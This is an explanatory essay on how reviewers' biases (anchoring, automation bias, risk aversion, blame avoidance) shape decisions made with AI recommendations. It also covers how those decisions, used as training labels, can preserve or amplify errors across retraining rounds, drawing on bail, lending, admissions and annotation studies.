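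Albright's research on Kentucky judges studies recommendations in real cases. Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants before trial since 1976. Under the version that took effect in March 2011, a defendant with 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. Judges at first saw the scores without recommendations. From June 2011 they also received recommendations, but only for defendants who scored below a cut-off, according to *Algorithmic Help* in the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous (2023).

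This change lets researchers study the effect of a recommendation separately from that of a score. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The judges could already see the scores, so better predictions probably don't explain the increase. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made a mistake less damaging for the judge, who has some protection from criticism if a defendant released as recommended commits a violent crime.

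In this case, avoiding blame produces leniency. It can also bring a decision-maker closer to the right threshold. The officer who fears a reprimand worth 4 units lends only above 0.89. If a recommendation to grant protects her from the reprimand, her threshold falls to the correct 0.80. But if she also feels that the AI is responsible for half of the real loss, she will treat L as 2 and her threshold will fall to 0.67, which is too low.

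Albright describes the results as consistent with reduced liability, but they do not prove it. Judges could also have taken the recommendations as a sign of how much risk the state was willing to accept, or followed them to save time. The protection seems to have helped some defendants more than others, since Albright found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score.

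Other evidence from Kentucky seems less dramatic. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, although the risk tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants. Judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools. This is compatible with the more dramatic evidence, because a large change in marginal cases can have a small effect on the overall rate, and some defendants who received lenient bail might have met stricter terms and been released anyway.

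### A randomised study in a Wisconsin court

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, report what they believe is the first randomised trial of risk scores in real court decisions. It took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, at hearings where a judge sets the terms for releasing someone after an arrest. Court staff gave the judge a printout only in even-numbered cases. It contained a recommendation and scores for the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime.

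In the first 1,891 cases, the judge made almost the same decisions with and without the printout:

| Decision | With the printout | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Release on a signed promise to return | 74.4% | 74.8% |
| Cash bail up to $1,000 | 13.7% | 14.0% |
| Cash bail above $1,000 | 11.9% | 11.2% |

The average effect is close to zero, but it may hide opposite changes for women and men. With the printout, 84% of women were released on a signed promise, compared with 79% without it. For men, the figures were 72% and 74%. Imai and colleagues' fuller analysis also suggests more leniency towards women and more strictness towards men whom the scores rated as risky. They call this evidence only suggestive, and differences this small could be due to chance. The results are also preliminary, because they cover only the first 12 of the about 30 months in which the trial assigned cases.

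Imai and colleagues also calculated when the recommendations would be the best choice, and found that they may be harsher than necessary unless the harm from a new crime is great enough. A judge who overrules a recommendation to set cash bail might therefore agree with the algorithm about the risk but give L a lower value. In that case, a developer who recorded the decision as a correction of the risk estimate would be misreading it.

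The trial can't test Albright's explanation directly. The printout combined scores with a recommendation, so the judge received both or neither, and the trial did not vary how much blame the judge would face for a mistake.

### Admissions officers and bankers

College admissions officers also seem to resist small changes in what an algorithm shows them. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment at a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions year. They trained two similarly accurate models to predict who would be admitted, and each model scored every applicant from 1 to 10. Officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. The scores differed for 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants, and the average difference across all applicants was about 1.5 points.

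When officers saw the higher score instead of the lower one, the applicant's chance of admission was 0.42 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. But the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 1.1 points. Such a rise would be an increase of more than a quarter, because only about 4% of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score.

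A high score at this university also wasn't a recommendation to admit. Officers used the scores to decide whose application to read first or more carefully, and no score led automatically to acceptance or rejection. An officer who rejected an applicant with a 9 was therefore not overruling a recommendation, and she couldn't cite one if someone questioned an unusual choice. The null result is compatible with Albright's finding, because the Kentucky judges had a recommendation that could protect them. Since every application came with a score, the experiment can't show whether having a score changes how officers weigh risk.

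For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) asked 27 bankers at a large German savings bank to assess ten personal loans each as possible investments for customers. The bankers gave a risk rating and a recommendation for each loan, first alone and then after seeing an AI's risk rating. Their answers moved towards the AI's, but their final recommendations still matched the AI's in only 70% of reviews. These were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's recommendations, but the difference was not significant.

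Part of the disagreement may come from different stakes. The AI recommended an investment if its expected payoff was higher than that of not investing. The bankers earned €10 for a correct recommendation, whether to invest or not, so their best threshold for recommending an investment was a 50% chance of default, whatever the interest rate. Yang and colleagues compare the accuracy of the recommendations but not whether the AI made the bankers more or less cautious, so their results are not evidence for or against a shift in thresholds.

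The customers' behaviour is more relevant to blame. In the second stage, customers decided whether to invest in ten loans, received advice and then decided again. They followed advice from a banker working with AI more closely than advice from the AI alone, especially on riskier loans. Calling the same advice purely human made no significant difference, so customers apparently didn't think that a banker with AI gave better advice than a banker alone. Yang and colleagues attribute the customers' preference mostly to emotional trust. They also mention that a human adviser can share the blame if an investment fails, but they didn't test this separately. If shared blame does matter, a customer can use a banker to deflect blame, just as a judge can use an algorithm.

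### Threatening people with a loss

Several experiments test loss aversion by describing the same payments as either gains or losses. Their results conflict on whether the threat of a loss makes people rely on AI more or less.

Bizer and colleagues had 200 students earn money from a tedious coding task, then choose whether an algorithm or a human expert would make an investment decision for them. One group had earned €5 and could lose €3 of it, with a 30% chance of loss with the algorithm and 40% with the expert. The other group had earned €2 and could win €3 more, with a 70% chance of winning with the algorithm and 60% with the expert. Students in both groups would therefore finish with either €2 or €5, and their expected payout was €4.10 with the algorithm and €3.80 with the expert.

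Among the students who could lose money, 23% chose the expert, compared with 9% of those who could win money (p = 0.007). Loss aversion alone predicts the opposite, because if losses count double, the algorithm's advantage feels like €0.60 to the first group and only €0.30 to the second. Bizer and colleagues suggest that a possible loss made the decision feel more serious, and that people are more averse to algorithms when the consequences seem severe.

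*Humans' Use of AI Assistance* reports almost the reverse. When participants earned money for doing well, they strongly preferred a human assistant, even after evidence that the AI performed better. When they lost money for doing badly, they delegated to the human and the AI at similar rates. The results may conflict partly because the two groups started with different preferences. Of Bizer and colleagues' students, 91% already chose the algorithm when they could only gain, so few were left who might switch to it. In both cases, the threat of a loss brought choices closer to an even split. The threat may have made people less sure of their usual preference, but two sets of experiments aren't enough to establish that.

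The threat of a loss can make people do less themselves when they work with an AI. In *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices with an AI Teammate*, Gurney, Miller and Pynadath had 397 people search for the best combination of settings on two dials. Participants did two rounds alone and then two with an AI that controlled one of the dials. With the AI's help, those trying to avoid losing points tested about 20 fewer combinations than they had alone and scored worse. Those trying to gain points tested only six fewer and scored about the same.

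Gurney and colleagues think that people in the loss group may have relied too much on the AI. But that group had also searched harder when working alone, so it had more effort to cut. Because everyone worked alone first, tiredness could explain some of the decline in both groups, though not easily the difference in their scores.

*Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) comes closest to studying an ordinary review of AI answers. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The analysis included 85 people: 40 expected fixed pay, and 45 expected to lose part of a bonus for each mistake. A mistake cost $0.80 of a possible $2 in half of the tasks and $0.10 of a possible $1 in the other half.

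People who stood to lose $0.80 switched to correct AI advice more often than people on fixed pay. When only $0.10 was at stake, people facing a loss were worse at resisting incorrect advice than those on fixed pay. Both effects were tiny, and accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with the threat of losses. The incentive was also weaker than it looks, because three mistakes could lose the whole $2 and people got about half of the answers wrong. But they received no feedback, so they could not know when they had nothing left to lose.

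Bizer and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2023) in which the difference between gains and losses affected people's trust in human advice but not in computer advice. These results don't all go in the same direction, and the experiments measured different things: whom people chose to decide for them, how hard they worked beside an AI, and whether they changed an answer. None of the participants risked blame from an employer, which a loan officer or a judge may fear most.

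Haduong and Smith also measured each person's risk aversion with a series of choices between safer and riskier gambles. The scores barely predicted how people used the AI's advice, although the researchers had expected cautious people to treat it more carefully. Haduong and Smith suspect the gambles didn't capture how people really behave. Another possible reason is that a gamble has an obviously safer option, while someone deciding whether to follow an AI may see either choice as the safe one.

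## How biased approvals become biased training data

A developer who trains a new model on a loan officer's answers usually has little more than the answers. They don't show which documents she skipped, which loan default she had in mind or whose reprimand she feared. If the developer treats every approval as proof that the recommendation was correct, the officer's mistakes become training labels. The damage depends on how many mistakes she made and whether they form a pattern that a model can learn.

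### One batch of 100 recommendations

Suppose an AI recommends granting or denying 100 loans and is right about 80 of them. The officer rejects 4 of the correct recommendations and approves 8 of the incorrect ones:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| Rejected | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Her approval rate is 84%, so the AI looks more accurate than it is. Of the recommendations she approves, 8 in 84 (9.5%) are wrong, and of those she rejects, 4 in 16 (25%) are correct.

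If the developer trains only on approved recommendations, he gets 84 examples, 9.5% of them wrong, and throws away the officer's 12 useful corrections. He can use the rejections too, because rejecting "grant" implies "deny" and the reverse. He then has 100 labels, of which 88 are correct. They are better than the AI's own answers, so a model trained on them could improve on the old one. (With more than two possible answers, as in a diagnosis, a rejection without a correction only rules one of them out.)

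The same labels are a poor test of the new model, because a developer who relied on them would pick a worse model over a better one. A model that got every case right would score 88%, while one that copied all of the officer's decisions, including her mistakes, would score 100%.

What the new model learns also depends on how the wrong approvals are distributed. Suppose the AI misreads the accounts of seasonal businesses and is wrong about all ten in the batch, and the officer approves eight of those recommendations. Then 80% of the labels for seasonal businesses are wrong, and a model that fits the data well will repeat the old model's error. If the eight wrong approvals were instead spread over many kinds of business, correct labels would outnumber wrong ones in each kind, and the model could still learn the right answers.

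### Why more data corrects only some mistakes

Numerical labels make the difference easier to calculate. Suppose officers correct the AI's proposed loan amounts, and the new model learns the average of n labels for similar loans. If each label has a random error with standard deviation s, and all of them share a systematic error b, the expected squared error of the average is

b² + s²/n.

Let s be 40,000 yuan and b be 10,000 yuan. The random part of the error is typically about 20,000 yuan with 4 labels, 4,000 yuan with 100 labels and 400 yuan with 10,000 labels. The systematic part is 10,000 yuan however many labels there are.

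Random mistakes don't average out completely. Rare kinds of loan may have too few labels for that, and random mistakes in yes/no labels also distort probabilities. Suppose 85% of a group of borrowers are creditworthy, and officers mislabel a random 10% of the group. They will label 78% as creditworthy (0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1). A lender that requires 80% would wrongly refuse the whole group, no matter how many labels it collected.

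An AI's errors are rarely random, because a model tends to treat similar cases alike. Different models can also make the same errors. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) compares language models' labels for online comments with those of simulated annotators who erred at random. If 20 annotators are each right 85% of the time and err independently, all 20 will be right on only about 4% of comments. The models were unanimously right far more often than random errors would produce, and they agreed with each other more than with the human labels, so their mistakes clustered on the same comments. A reviewer who approves one such mistake will probably see it again in similar cases.

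### When several reviewers saw the same suggestion

Many labelling projects ask several people to judge each item and treat their agreement as a sign of quality. Suppose two officers each make 12 mistakes in the batch of 100, so both are 88% accurate. They agree on all 100 labels if they make the same mistakes, but on only 76 if none of their mistakes coincide.

Agreement is more informative when people work separately, because they have fewer reasons to make the same mistakes than when they see the same suggestion. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement may overstate the quality of labels when everyone started from the same AI output.

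Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues (2026), in *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, measured how much more specialists agree when they correct an AI's markings than when they mark images by hand. Three senior eye specialists marked signs of diabetic eye disease by hand in 51 photographs. On average, the area that two specialists both marked was only 16% of the area that at least one of them marked. One of the three and two junior colleagues then labelled 16 of the photographs by correcting an AI's markings. The overlap was 71%, and more than 90% of the lesions came directly from the AI's markings. If all three had accepted those markings unchanged, the overlap would have been 100%, regardless of their accuracy.

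Some of the increase may reflect better labels. The specialists working by hand had marked specks of dust on the camera lens as tiny aneurysms, and the AI may have helped people avoid such mistakes. The second group also contained different people and saw fewer images. Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues had no independent set of correct labels, so they couldn't tell how much of the agreement came from accuracy and how much from copying.

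They also report that a basic model had a 43% overlap with the labels in an existing dataset, far above the 16% overlap among the specialists. But experts had made that dataset by correcting AI-generated maps, so the model may have scored well partly because its test labels had started as another model's output.

### What each bias does to the labels

When reviewers approve an AI's errors because of **automation bias**, those errors enter the training data as approved answers. *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists on outlining organs and tumours, suggests that automation bias may be the cause if the final outlines match the same AI's suggestions more and more closely while radiologists spend less time adjusting them. A run of easier scans could produce the same pattern, so the developer would still need some cases with known answers.

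Few projects seem to measure the problem directly. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a labelling system for eye images in which doctors always start from the AI's labels. Two doctors review the flagged cases, but the paper leaves measuring the rate of wrongly confirmed labels to future work.

**Anchoring** moves labels towards the AI's prediction. With w as the weight of advice,

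label = (1 − w) × independent judgment + w × prediction.

Subtracting the prediction from both sides gives

label − prediction = (1 − w) × (independent judgment − prediction).

The officer who moved from 150,000 yuan to 250,000 after seeing the AI's 300,000 gave the AI's figure a weight of two-thirds. By her own initial judgment, the AI was 150,000 yuan too high, but she recorded a correction of only 50,000. The new model is therefore trained on a third of the correction she initially thought was needed.

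Giving the AI a high weight can be right for a decision and still produce poor training data. For the officer with an error variance of 4 and the AI with a variance of 1, the best weight on the AI's figure for a single loan was 0.8. Now suppose that her errors vary randomly from loan to loan, while the AI is always off by 1 unit in the same direction on loans of one kind. The expected squared error of the average label for that kind of loan is as follows:

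| Number of labels averaged | Officer works alone | Officer gives the AI a weight of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

For one loan, the officer's decision is much better if she follows the AI closely. But a model trained on more than six labels of the same kind learns more if the officers who gave them never saw the AI's figure. A lender may therefore want its officers to follow the AI when deciding loans, but to judge without seeing its figure when producing training data.

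**Availability** makes a label depend on when someone reviewed the case. An officer who refuses loans to restaurants for a week after a memorable default will give opposite labels to nearly identical applications. If the developer trains on a full year of her decisions, that week makes up about 2% of the labels and does little harm. If he trains only on the latest week, or if news of the default makes every officer wary of restaurants for months, the new model will learn to refuse restaurants too.

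Availability bias can also change which cases get labeled. In the days after diagnosing a blood clot, the emergency doctors tested more patients for clots and so obtained more test results. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), on predicting heart attacks and related conditions, cites research showing that unequal testing can systematically bias training labels.

**Risk aversion** puts the reviewer's own threshold into the labels. If a lender's threshold is an 80% chance of repayment, a loan officer who counts losses double will approve only borrowers above 89% and label those in between "deny". A model trained on her decisions will learn her threshold instead of the lender's, and the data can't correct it because these borrowers never got loans to repay.

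### A normal approval rate with wrong labels

The approval rate is easy to monitor, but it reveals little about the labels. Let A be the number of wrong approvals and R the number of wrong rejections among N recommendations. Then

approval rate = AI's accuracy + (A − R)/N,

and, for decisions with two possible answers,

share of wrong labels = (A + R)/N.

A reviewer's approval rate can match the AI's accuracy even when many of her labels are wrong, because wrong approvals offset wrong rejections. Suppose an officer reviews 100 recommendations, of which 80 are correct. She approves 12 incorrect ones because she didn't check them, and rejects 12 correct ones because she fears a default. Her approval rate is 80%, the same as the AI's accuracy, but 24 of her 100 labels are wrong.

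Risk aversion can do this without help from another bias. Suppose the AI recommends granting 50 loans and denying 50, and is right about 40 in each group. A cautious officer rejects all 10 incorrect grants but also 8 correct ones. She approves all 40 correct denials and 8 incorrect ones. She has approved 80 of the 100 recommendations, which again looks normal, but all 16 of her mistakes deny loans to applicants who should have received them. Half of the applicants deserved a loan, but she labels only 34% as deserving one. Separate approval rates would reveal the imbalance (64% for grants and 96% for denials), although they could also mean that the AI was worse at recommending grants.

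### Outcomes that nobody observes

A developer can avoid some of these problems by training on what happened after the decision instead of on the reviewer's approval. If the officer wrongly approves a recommendation to grant a loan, the default will eventually expose the error. But no outcome will expose a wrongly approved recommendation to deny one, because the applicant never gets the chance to repay.

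This is the problem of selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) explains it with bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant returns for the hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. The judges' choices determine which cases have known outcomes, so those cases are not a random sample.

Suppose 100 seasonal businesses apply for a loan. The officer talks to all the owners, lends to the 40 who have a convincing plan for the quiet months and refuses the other 60. Of the 40 loans, 36 are repaid. Of the 60 refused, 30 would have repaid too, though nobody knows this. The model receives data about the businesses but none about the conversations.

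| How the developer treats refused applicants | Apparent repayment rate |
|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 90% |
| Counts them as defaults | 36% |
| Knows their true outcomes (impossible in practice) | 66% |

With the same payoffs as before (a gain of 1 unit or a loss of 4), the lender's threshold is 80%. A model trained on the 40 known outcomes would recommend lending to all 100 applicants, which would lose 70 units, while the officer's own decisions earned 20. A model that counted refusals as defaults would recommend lending to no one. The officer did nothing wrong in this example, so selective labels can mislead a model even if the reviewer is unbiased.

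The mistake of counting refusals as defaults is easy to make. In the notation of *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), the recorded label is

Y = Z × Y\*,

where Y\* is the true outcome and Z is 1 if someone observed it and 0 if not. With 1 for a repaid loan and 0 for a default, a refused borrower also gets a 0. The two zeros look the same unless the developer keeps Z as well.

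The model overrated seasonal businesses because the officer knew something that the data left out. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden reasons makes predictions inaccurate and tests misleading, since the test data omit the same reasons. If the officer's reasons are all in the data, statisticians can correct for them by weighting the kinds of applicant she rarely accepted more heavily. If she accepted one restaurant in ten, each restaurant loan can count for ten applicants. But if she refused every restaurant, there is no loan to reweight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that such gaps are common, because people consistently refuse the cases that seem clearest to them. A very risk-averse officer creates more of these gaps.

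Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution, called contraction, uses differences between decision-makers. Suppose two loan officers receive similar applicants, and one lends to 80 in 100 while the other lends to 60. The lender knows what happened to all 80 of the lenient officer's loans. It can have the model remove the 20 it considers riskiest, count the defaults among the remaining 60, and compare them with the strict officer's defaults. This works even if the officers had reasons that are missing from the data. Contraction can't test the model on applicants whom even the lenient officer refused.

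Doctors have long known of a similar problem, called verification bias. If only some patients get the definitive test, a study of those patients can misestimate how accurate another test is for the whole population. Recommender systems for films or products have this problem too, because users give feedback only on what the system recommended (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025, *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*). In each case, the evaluation data come from the decision process that the developer is trying to improve (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*).

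### Experiments with suggested labels

When reviewers label data, researchers can compare the labels people give with and without an AI's suggestions. Labeling with AI suggestions is common. According to *State of abdominal CT datasets*, experts labeled 35% of the datasets it reviewed by refining AI-generated labels, and 60% by hand.

Linguists worked this way long before language models. In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, Fort and Sagot (2010) studied two people who labelled each word in English sentences as a noun, an adjective and so on. The two people first labelled 50 sentences by hand. Later they corrected labels that two programs had given the same sentences. An accurate program had labelled 25 of them, and a weaker one had labelled the other 25.

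| Accuracy of the final labels | By hand | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1, program 96.4% accurate | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Annotator 2, program 96.4% accurate | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Annotator 1, program 81.6% accurate | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Annotator 2, program 81.6% accurate | 94.6% | 95.2% |

Both programs' suggestions helped the weaker annotator. The better annotator did no better with the accurate program and did worse with the other. With good suggestions, ten sentences took about 2.5 minutes, instead of 7.5 for one annotator and 11.5 for the other.

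The type of error changed even where accuracy hardly did. Annotator 1 made more random mistakes when working by hand and more systematic ones when using the accurate program. For example, this annotator labelled four past participles as adjectives, a typical mistake of that program. Accuracy was 98.2% on 512 words and punctuation marks, so these four were a large share of only about nine mistakes. With two annotators and 25 sentences per comparison, the experiment illustrates the effect better than it measures its size. The pattern still matters for training, because a new program can learn a repeated mistake more easily than unrelated ones.

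In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) provide the best recent evidence. They recruited 410 people online to tag excerpts from community conversations. The main experiment used 200 excerpts about health and vaccination in New York and a list of 20 tags, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked without AI, while others saw tags from the language models GPT-4 or Llama 3.1.

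People chose 40% of GPT-4's tags by majority vote when they worked without its suggestions. When they saw the suggestions, they chose 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented them. All five people agreed on 8% of GPT-4's tags when they worked without the suggestions, and on 38% when the screen had already highlighted them.

Majority voting normally protects a dataset from individual mistakes, but it can amplify a bias that the reviewers share. Suppose an AI suggestion raises each reviewer's chance of choosing a tag from 45% to 70%. The chance that at least three of five reviewers choose it then rises from 41% to 84%.

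The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude from the data. The crowd found 4 excerpts in which people said they based their vaccine decisions on data when it worked alone, and 19 when it had GPT-4's suggestions, which made a rare reason appear to be one of the more common ones.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored the models against the labels that people had made. They used the F1 score, which is high only if the model finds most of the crowd's tags and adds few others, with 1 as a perfect score:

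| Model | Scored on labels made without suggestions | Scored on labels made with its own suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The models' answers were the same in both columns. Only the answer key changed, so the higher scores don't show that either model was better.

It is harder to say whether the labels became worse. The task was subjective, and people working alone often disagreed. With 20 tags to consider, they may have overlooked some that applied, and the suggestions may have reminded people of these. Inattention doesn't easily explain the results, because people failed simple comprehension checks about equally often with and without suggestions. But those checks used questions with nearly unanimous answers, where a bad suggestion would have been easy to spot. Comparing the GPT-4 group's labels with the Llama group's would help. If the suggestions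 mainly reminded people of tags that really applied, the two groups should have ended up with similar labels. If people were copying, each group's labels should have moved towards those of its own model. This test would still be imperfect, because the two models agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either did with the unaided crowd.

People seem to follow suggestions most when the right answer is unclear, which is also when a developer most needs independent judgments. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) had annotators identify objects in images with and without a proposed answer. Annotators leaned towards confirming the proposal, but the size of the effect varied with the dataset and how ambiguous the object was.

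*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found much less influence in a small check. Two annotators reviewed a language model's emotion labels for 40 texts and agreed with them 70–80% of the time. When they labelled without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the team went back to showing the model's labels for the next 160 texts. The sample is too small to rule out an important effect, but the extra time explains why teams are tempted to skip the blind comparison. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, however, people took longer with GPT-4's suggestions (66 to 79 seconds per excerpt) than without them (54 seconds), partly because they also had to rate the suggestions.

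Researchers may also judge a model against labels that a model suggested. For *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), two annotators with chemistry expertise first labelled 166 lines of tutoring dialogue independently. They later confirmed or replaced every label that a language model had given to other dialogues, and the results became the study's "gold standard". This approach was reasonable, since the model is sometimes right when it disagrees with a person. But scoring the model against labels it first suggested can't show how often the annotators accepted its mistakes. Another model may also lose points for correct answers that differ from those mistakes. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) similarly warns that using a model to clean test data can favour the models most like it.

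## How retraining preserves or amplifies the bias

Developers usually retrain a model more than once. Officers review the new model's recommendations and their answers go into the next training set, so an error that survives one round can return in the next. Retraining corrects the error if it shrinks towards the one officers would make without AI, preserves it if it stays about the same, and amplifies it if it becomes larger in the model than it was in people's own judgments.

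### One error over many rounds

A simple illustrative model shows when to expect each result. Suppose an AI proposes loan amounts for seasonal businesses that are too high by e on average. Officers working alone would be too high by b. They give the AI's figure a weight of w, which makes their labels too high by (1 − w)b + we. Let a be any further distortion that training adds. The next model's error is then

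new e = (1 − w)b + we + a.

The error stops changing when the new e equals the old one, which happens at

e = b + a / (1 − w).

Suppose the first model is 50,000 yuan too high and the officers alone would be 10,000 too high. The table gives the model's error in thousands of yuan:

| Retraining rounds | w = 0.5, a = 0 | w = 0.9, a = 0 | w = 0.5, a = 5 | w = 0.9, a = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
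| 1 | 30 | 46 | 35 | 51 |
| 5 | 11.3 | 33.6 | 20.9 | 54.1 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 23.9 | 20.0 | 56.5 |
| Long run | 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 |

If training adds no distortion, anchoring only slows the correction, but the delay can be long. With a weight of 0.9, the model needs about 33 rounds to get as close to the officers' own error as it would in five rounds with a weight of 0.5. A lender that retrains once a year would see the error persist for years, and with a weight of 1 the error would never shrink.

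If training adds a distortion, anchoring multiplies it. An anchoring weight of 0.5 increases the 5,000 yuan distortion to 10,000 yuan, and a weight of 0.9 increases it to 50,000 yuan. In the last column, the model ends up worse than it started.

The correction moves the model towards the officers' error, so it may not be an improvement. If the first model had been exactly right, retraining it on these officers' labels would have made it worse until its recommendations were 10,000 yuan too high.

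The equation assumes that each model learns only from the newest labels, that there are enough labels for random errors to average out, and that w, b and a stay constant. In practice, developers often keep old data, which slows any change in the bias, and reviewers change their habits. The distortion can also be negative and offset part of the human error. For yes/no labels, the equation still works if e and b are the excess shares of "yes" answers and w is the share of disagreements in which the reviewer switches to the AI's answer, provided that she switches equally often in both directions.

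### Turning uncertainty into a firm answer

Training can add a distortion even when the model has learned the right probabilities. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) give the example of photographs of female health workers who could be doctors or nurses, with nothing in the picture to tell which. Two-thirds of the photographs in the dataset are labeled "nurse". A model maximizes its accuracy by always answering "nurse", which is right two-thirds of the time. If it instead answered "nurse" for a random two-thirds of the photographs, it would keep the proportion right but be correct on only five in nine. If the more accurate model's answers become labels, the next dataset will contain too many nurses.

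Counting refused borrowers as defaults has the same effect, because it records a repayment rate of 0% for a group in which 75% would repay.

Taori and Hashimoto worked out how far such a distortion can grow. In each round of their set-up, people add m new labels of their own and accept k labels from the current model without changing them. Let δ be the most by which training can shift the bias away from that of its training data. If δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows, the total amplification can never exceed

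δ × (m + k) / m.

This is the same multiplier as in the equation above, because the weight on the model is now the share of new labels it supplies, k / (m + k). If the model supplies 80% of new labels, the multiplier is 5, and if it supplies half, the multiplier is 2. Amplification therefore stays bounded as long as people keep contributing labels that the model hasn't influenced, but the bound is useful only if δ is small.

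Experiments by Taori and Hashimoto illustrate both cases. In the first, half of the images in a dataset showed dogs. After 90 rounds of retraining, the share of images that the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Overall accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively because the dataset had grown tenfold, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the rise in dog labels.

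The second experiment used pictures of activities, such as cooking, in which the people were mostly women. About 70% of the labels were female, but the first model answered "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the labels and 95% when it supplied half. The bound was uninformative because it was five times the 20-point distortion, or 100 points. Most of the amplification came from training the first model, before any feedback, and the later rounds added only 5 to 7 points.

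The third experiment, on the small language model GPT-2, suggests that the effect of retraining depends heavily on how a model picks its answers. One version drew its words partly at random from the likely ones, while another searched for the most probable continuation. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in the first version and from 2.5 to 5.7 in the second, which exceeded the estimated bound. Toxic language in the second version fell from 14.5% to 11.5% of outputs, although 23% of the original texts were toxic. A feedback loop can therefore make a trait either rarer or more common than it was in the human data.

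In all three experiments, the human labels came from people the model had never influenced. These conditions are more favorable than those in an office where every reviewer sees the AI's recommendation first.

### Training only on what reviewers approved

A developer who trains only on approved recommendations can amplify the reviewers' bias with each round of retraining. Suppose an AI recommends denying 60% of applications from seasonal businesses and granting 40%. Cautious officers approve 90% of the denials but only 60% of the grants. Out of 100 recommendations, the developer keeps 54 denials and 24 grants, so 69% of the training examples are denials. If each new model recommends denial at the rate in its training data and the officers behave as before, the share of denials rises to 77% in the second round and 92% by the fifth, and continues towards 100%.

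If the developer also used the rejections, the share of denials would rise to 70%, then 75%, and settle at 80%, which may still be far too high.

In the first case, the officers' approval rate also rises, from 78% to 88% after five rounds, because the AI increasingly recommends what they like to approve. A manager could easily take this as proof that the model has improved and tell the officers to spend less time checking, which would lead them to give the AI more weight. In the earlier table, raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the long-run error from 20,000 to 60,000 yuan, even though training added the same distortion at both weights.

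Selective labels make the problem harder to notice. A well-known example is the mathematical model of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues (2018), in which a police force sends patrols wherever patrols have discovered crime before. If the force learns only from the crimes that patrols discover, even a slight difference in crime between two areas eventually leads the force to send every patrol to the same area.

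### People who take on the AI's bias

So far the reviewers' own error has stayed fixed. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether working with a biased AI changes people's own error. Their main experiment had three steps.

First, 50 people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time, a bias of about 3 percentage points.

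Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new groups, again half of them sadder. The network answered "more sad" 65.3% of the time, so the bias had grown from 3 points to 15. To find out why, they trained the same network on other sets of labels:

| Training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Bias in the labels | Bias of the network |
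|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct answers with a small bias added | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers with a small bias added | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The bias grew only when the labels were also noisy. A network can't learn anything about the faces from random labels, so its best strategy is to always give the more common answer, as with the nurses. Random mistakes by reviewers can therefore enlarge a small systematic bias when a model has to give a firm answer, even though they may average out when a developer estimates a number.

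In the third step, 50 new people did the task. Working alone, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time, so they started with almost no bias. They then judged 300 more groups of faces, and after each answer they saw the network's answer and could change their own. They switched in 32.7% of disagreements. More importantly, the share of "more sad" among their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer for that group, rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last.

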